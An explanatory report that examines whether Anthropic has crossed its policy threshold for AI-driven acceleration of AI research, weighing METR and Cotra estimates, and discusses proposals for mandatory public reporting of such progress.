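One objection is that nobody can prove a negative. If benchmarks are noisy, a company might need many more model releases to rule out a doubling, and would meanwhile pay for safeguards it didn't need. Cheaper safeguards that start at a lower threshold would reduce that cost. Anthropic suggests in its policy that adding such thresholds may be sensible.

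### Anthropic's threshold

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives two ways to reach the threshold for automated research. Either AI models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The second has three conditions:

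1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and also at double the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models.
2. It is plausible that the automation of research is responsible for a substantial part of the doubling.
3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

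Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, "effective compute" grows 9-fold, so at double the pace it would grow 81-fold (9²) in a year. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress.

Reaching the threshold wouldn't require Anthropic to stop. Its plans at that level include doing ambitious security research, keeping central logs of all critical AI development, and having AI systems check those logs for problems. It also recommends stronger protections for the whole industry, but doesn't commit to adopting them on its own.

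#### Has Anthropic crossed it?

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. METR thought it plausible that the company's models of July 15 had already crossed its early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatic acceleration.

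Cotra (2026) quotes the filing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and goes further, arguing that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra bases this on METR's finding that progress is about twice as fast, and on the view that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration today. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

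The second condition looks easy to meet because it requires only that AI's role be plausible, but the first is harder. METR's central estimate of 1.9 compares recent progress with Anthropic's earlier trend, not with Anthropic's fastest stretch over three generations. If that stretch was 10% faster than the trend, the ratio falls to 1.7.

Anthropic must also compare its progress with the rate it would expect without AI, which Cotra's summary of the policy leaves out. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, research is going about 1.6 times as fast as it would without AI's added help, as calculated earlier, which is well short of double. However, METR's range extends to 3, and the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects.

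The public evidence therefore makes a crossing plausible but doesn't establish it, so METR's wording fits better than Cotra's. By the cost argument above, plausibility may be enough reason to put the safeguards in place. Anthropic's promised analysis is supposed to cover this question, because ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish as saying it will include where the company stands against its policy.

### Proposals for mandatory reporting

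In its September report, OpenAI proposed that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress toward recursive self-improvement. It plans to keep publishing figures even without such a rule. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to go beyond disclosure by making the companies' voluntary safety frameworks mandatory and having outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforce them.

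Anthropic has also suggested that other companies publish figures like its own. Its R&D Automation Index grades work from AL0, where AI has no role, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The 26% in the title is the share of work at AL4, where AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people oversee it. More than 90% of the work involves AI at least as a collaborator, and none of the measured areas has reached AL5. Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

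Without common definitions, a reporting rule could produce figures that nobody can compare. One company might report agent-workdays and another the share of work that AI leads, and each could change its method between reports. A useful rule would set shared definitions, require companies to recalculate old figures whenever a method changed, and cover unreleased models. METR's estimate for Anthropic would have been lower without the unreleased models.

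The main objection is that details of what drives the speedup could help competitors go faster, which McCandlish raised against publishing METR's evidence. A rule could therefore let companies send sensitive figures only to auditors or a regulator. The amount of compute used for experiments is a good candidate, because it would help determine how much of the acceleration comes from AI but could also reveal a company's research strategy.
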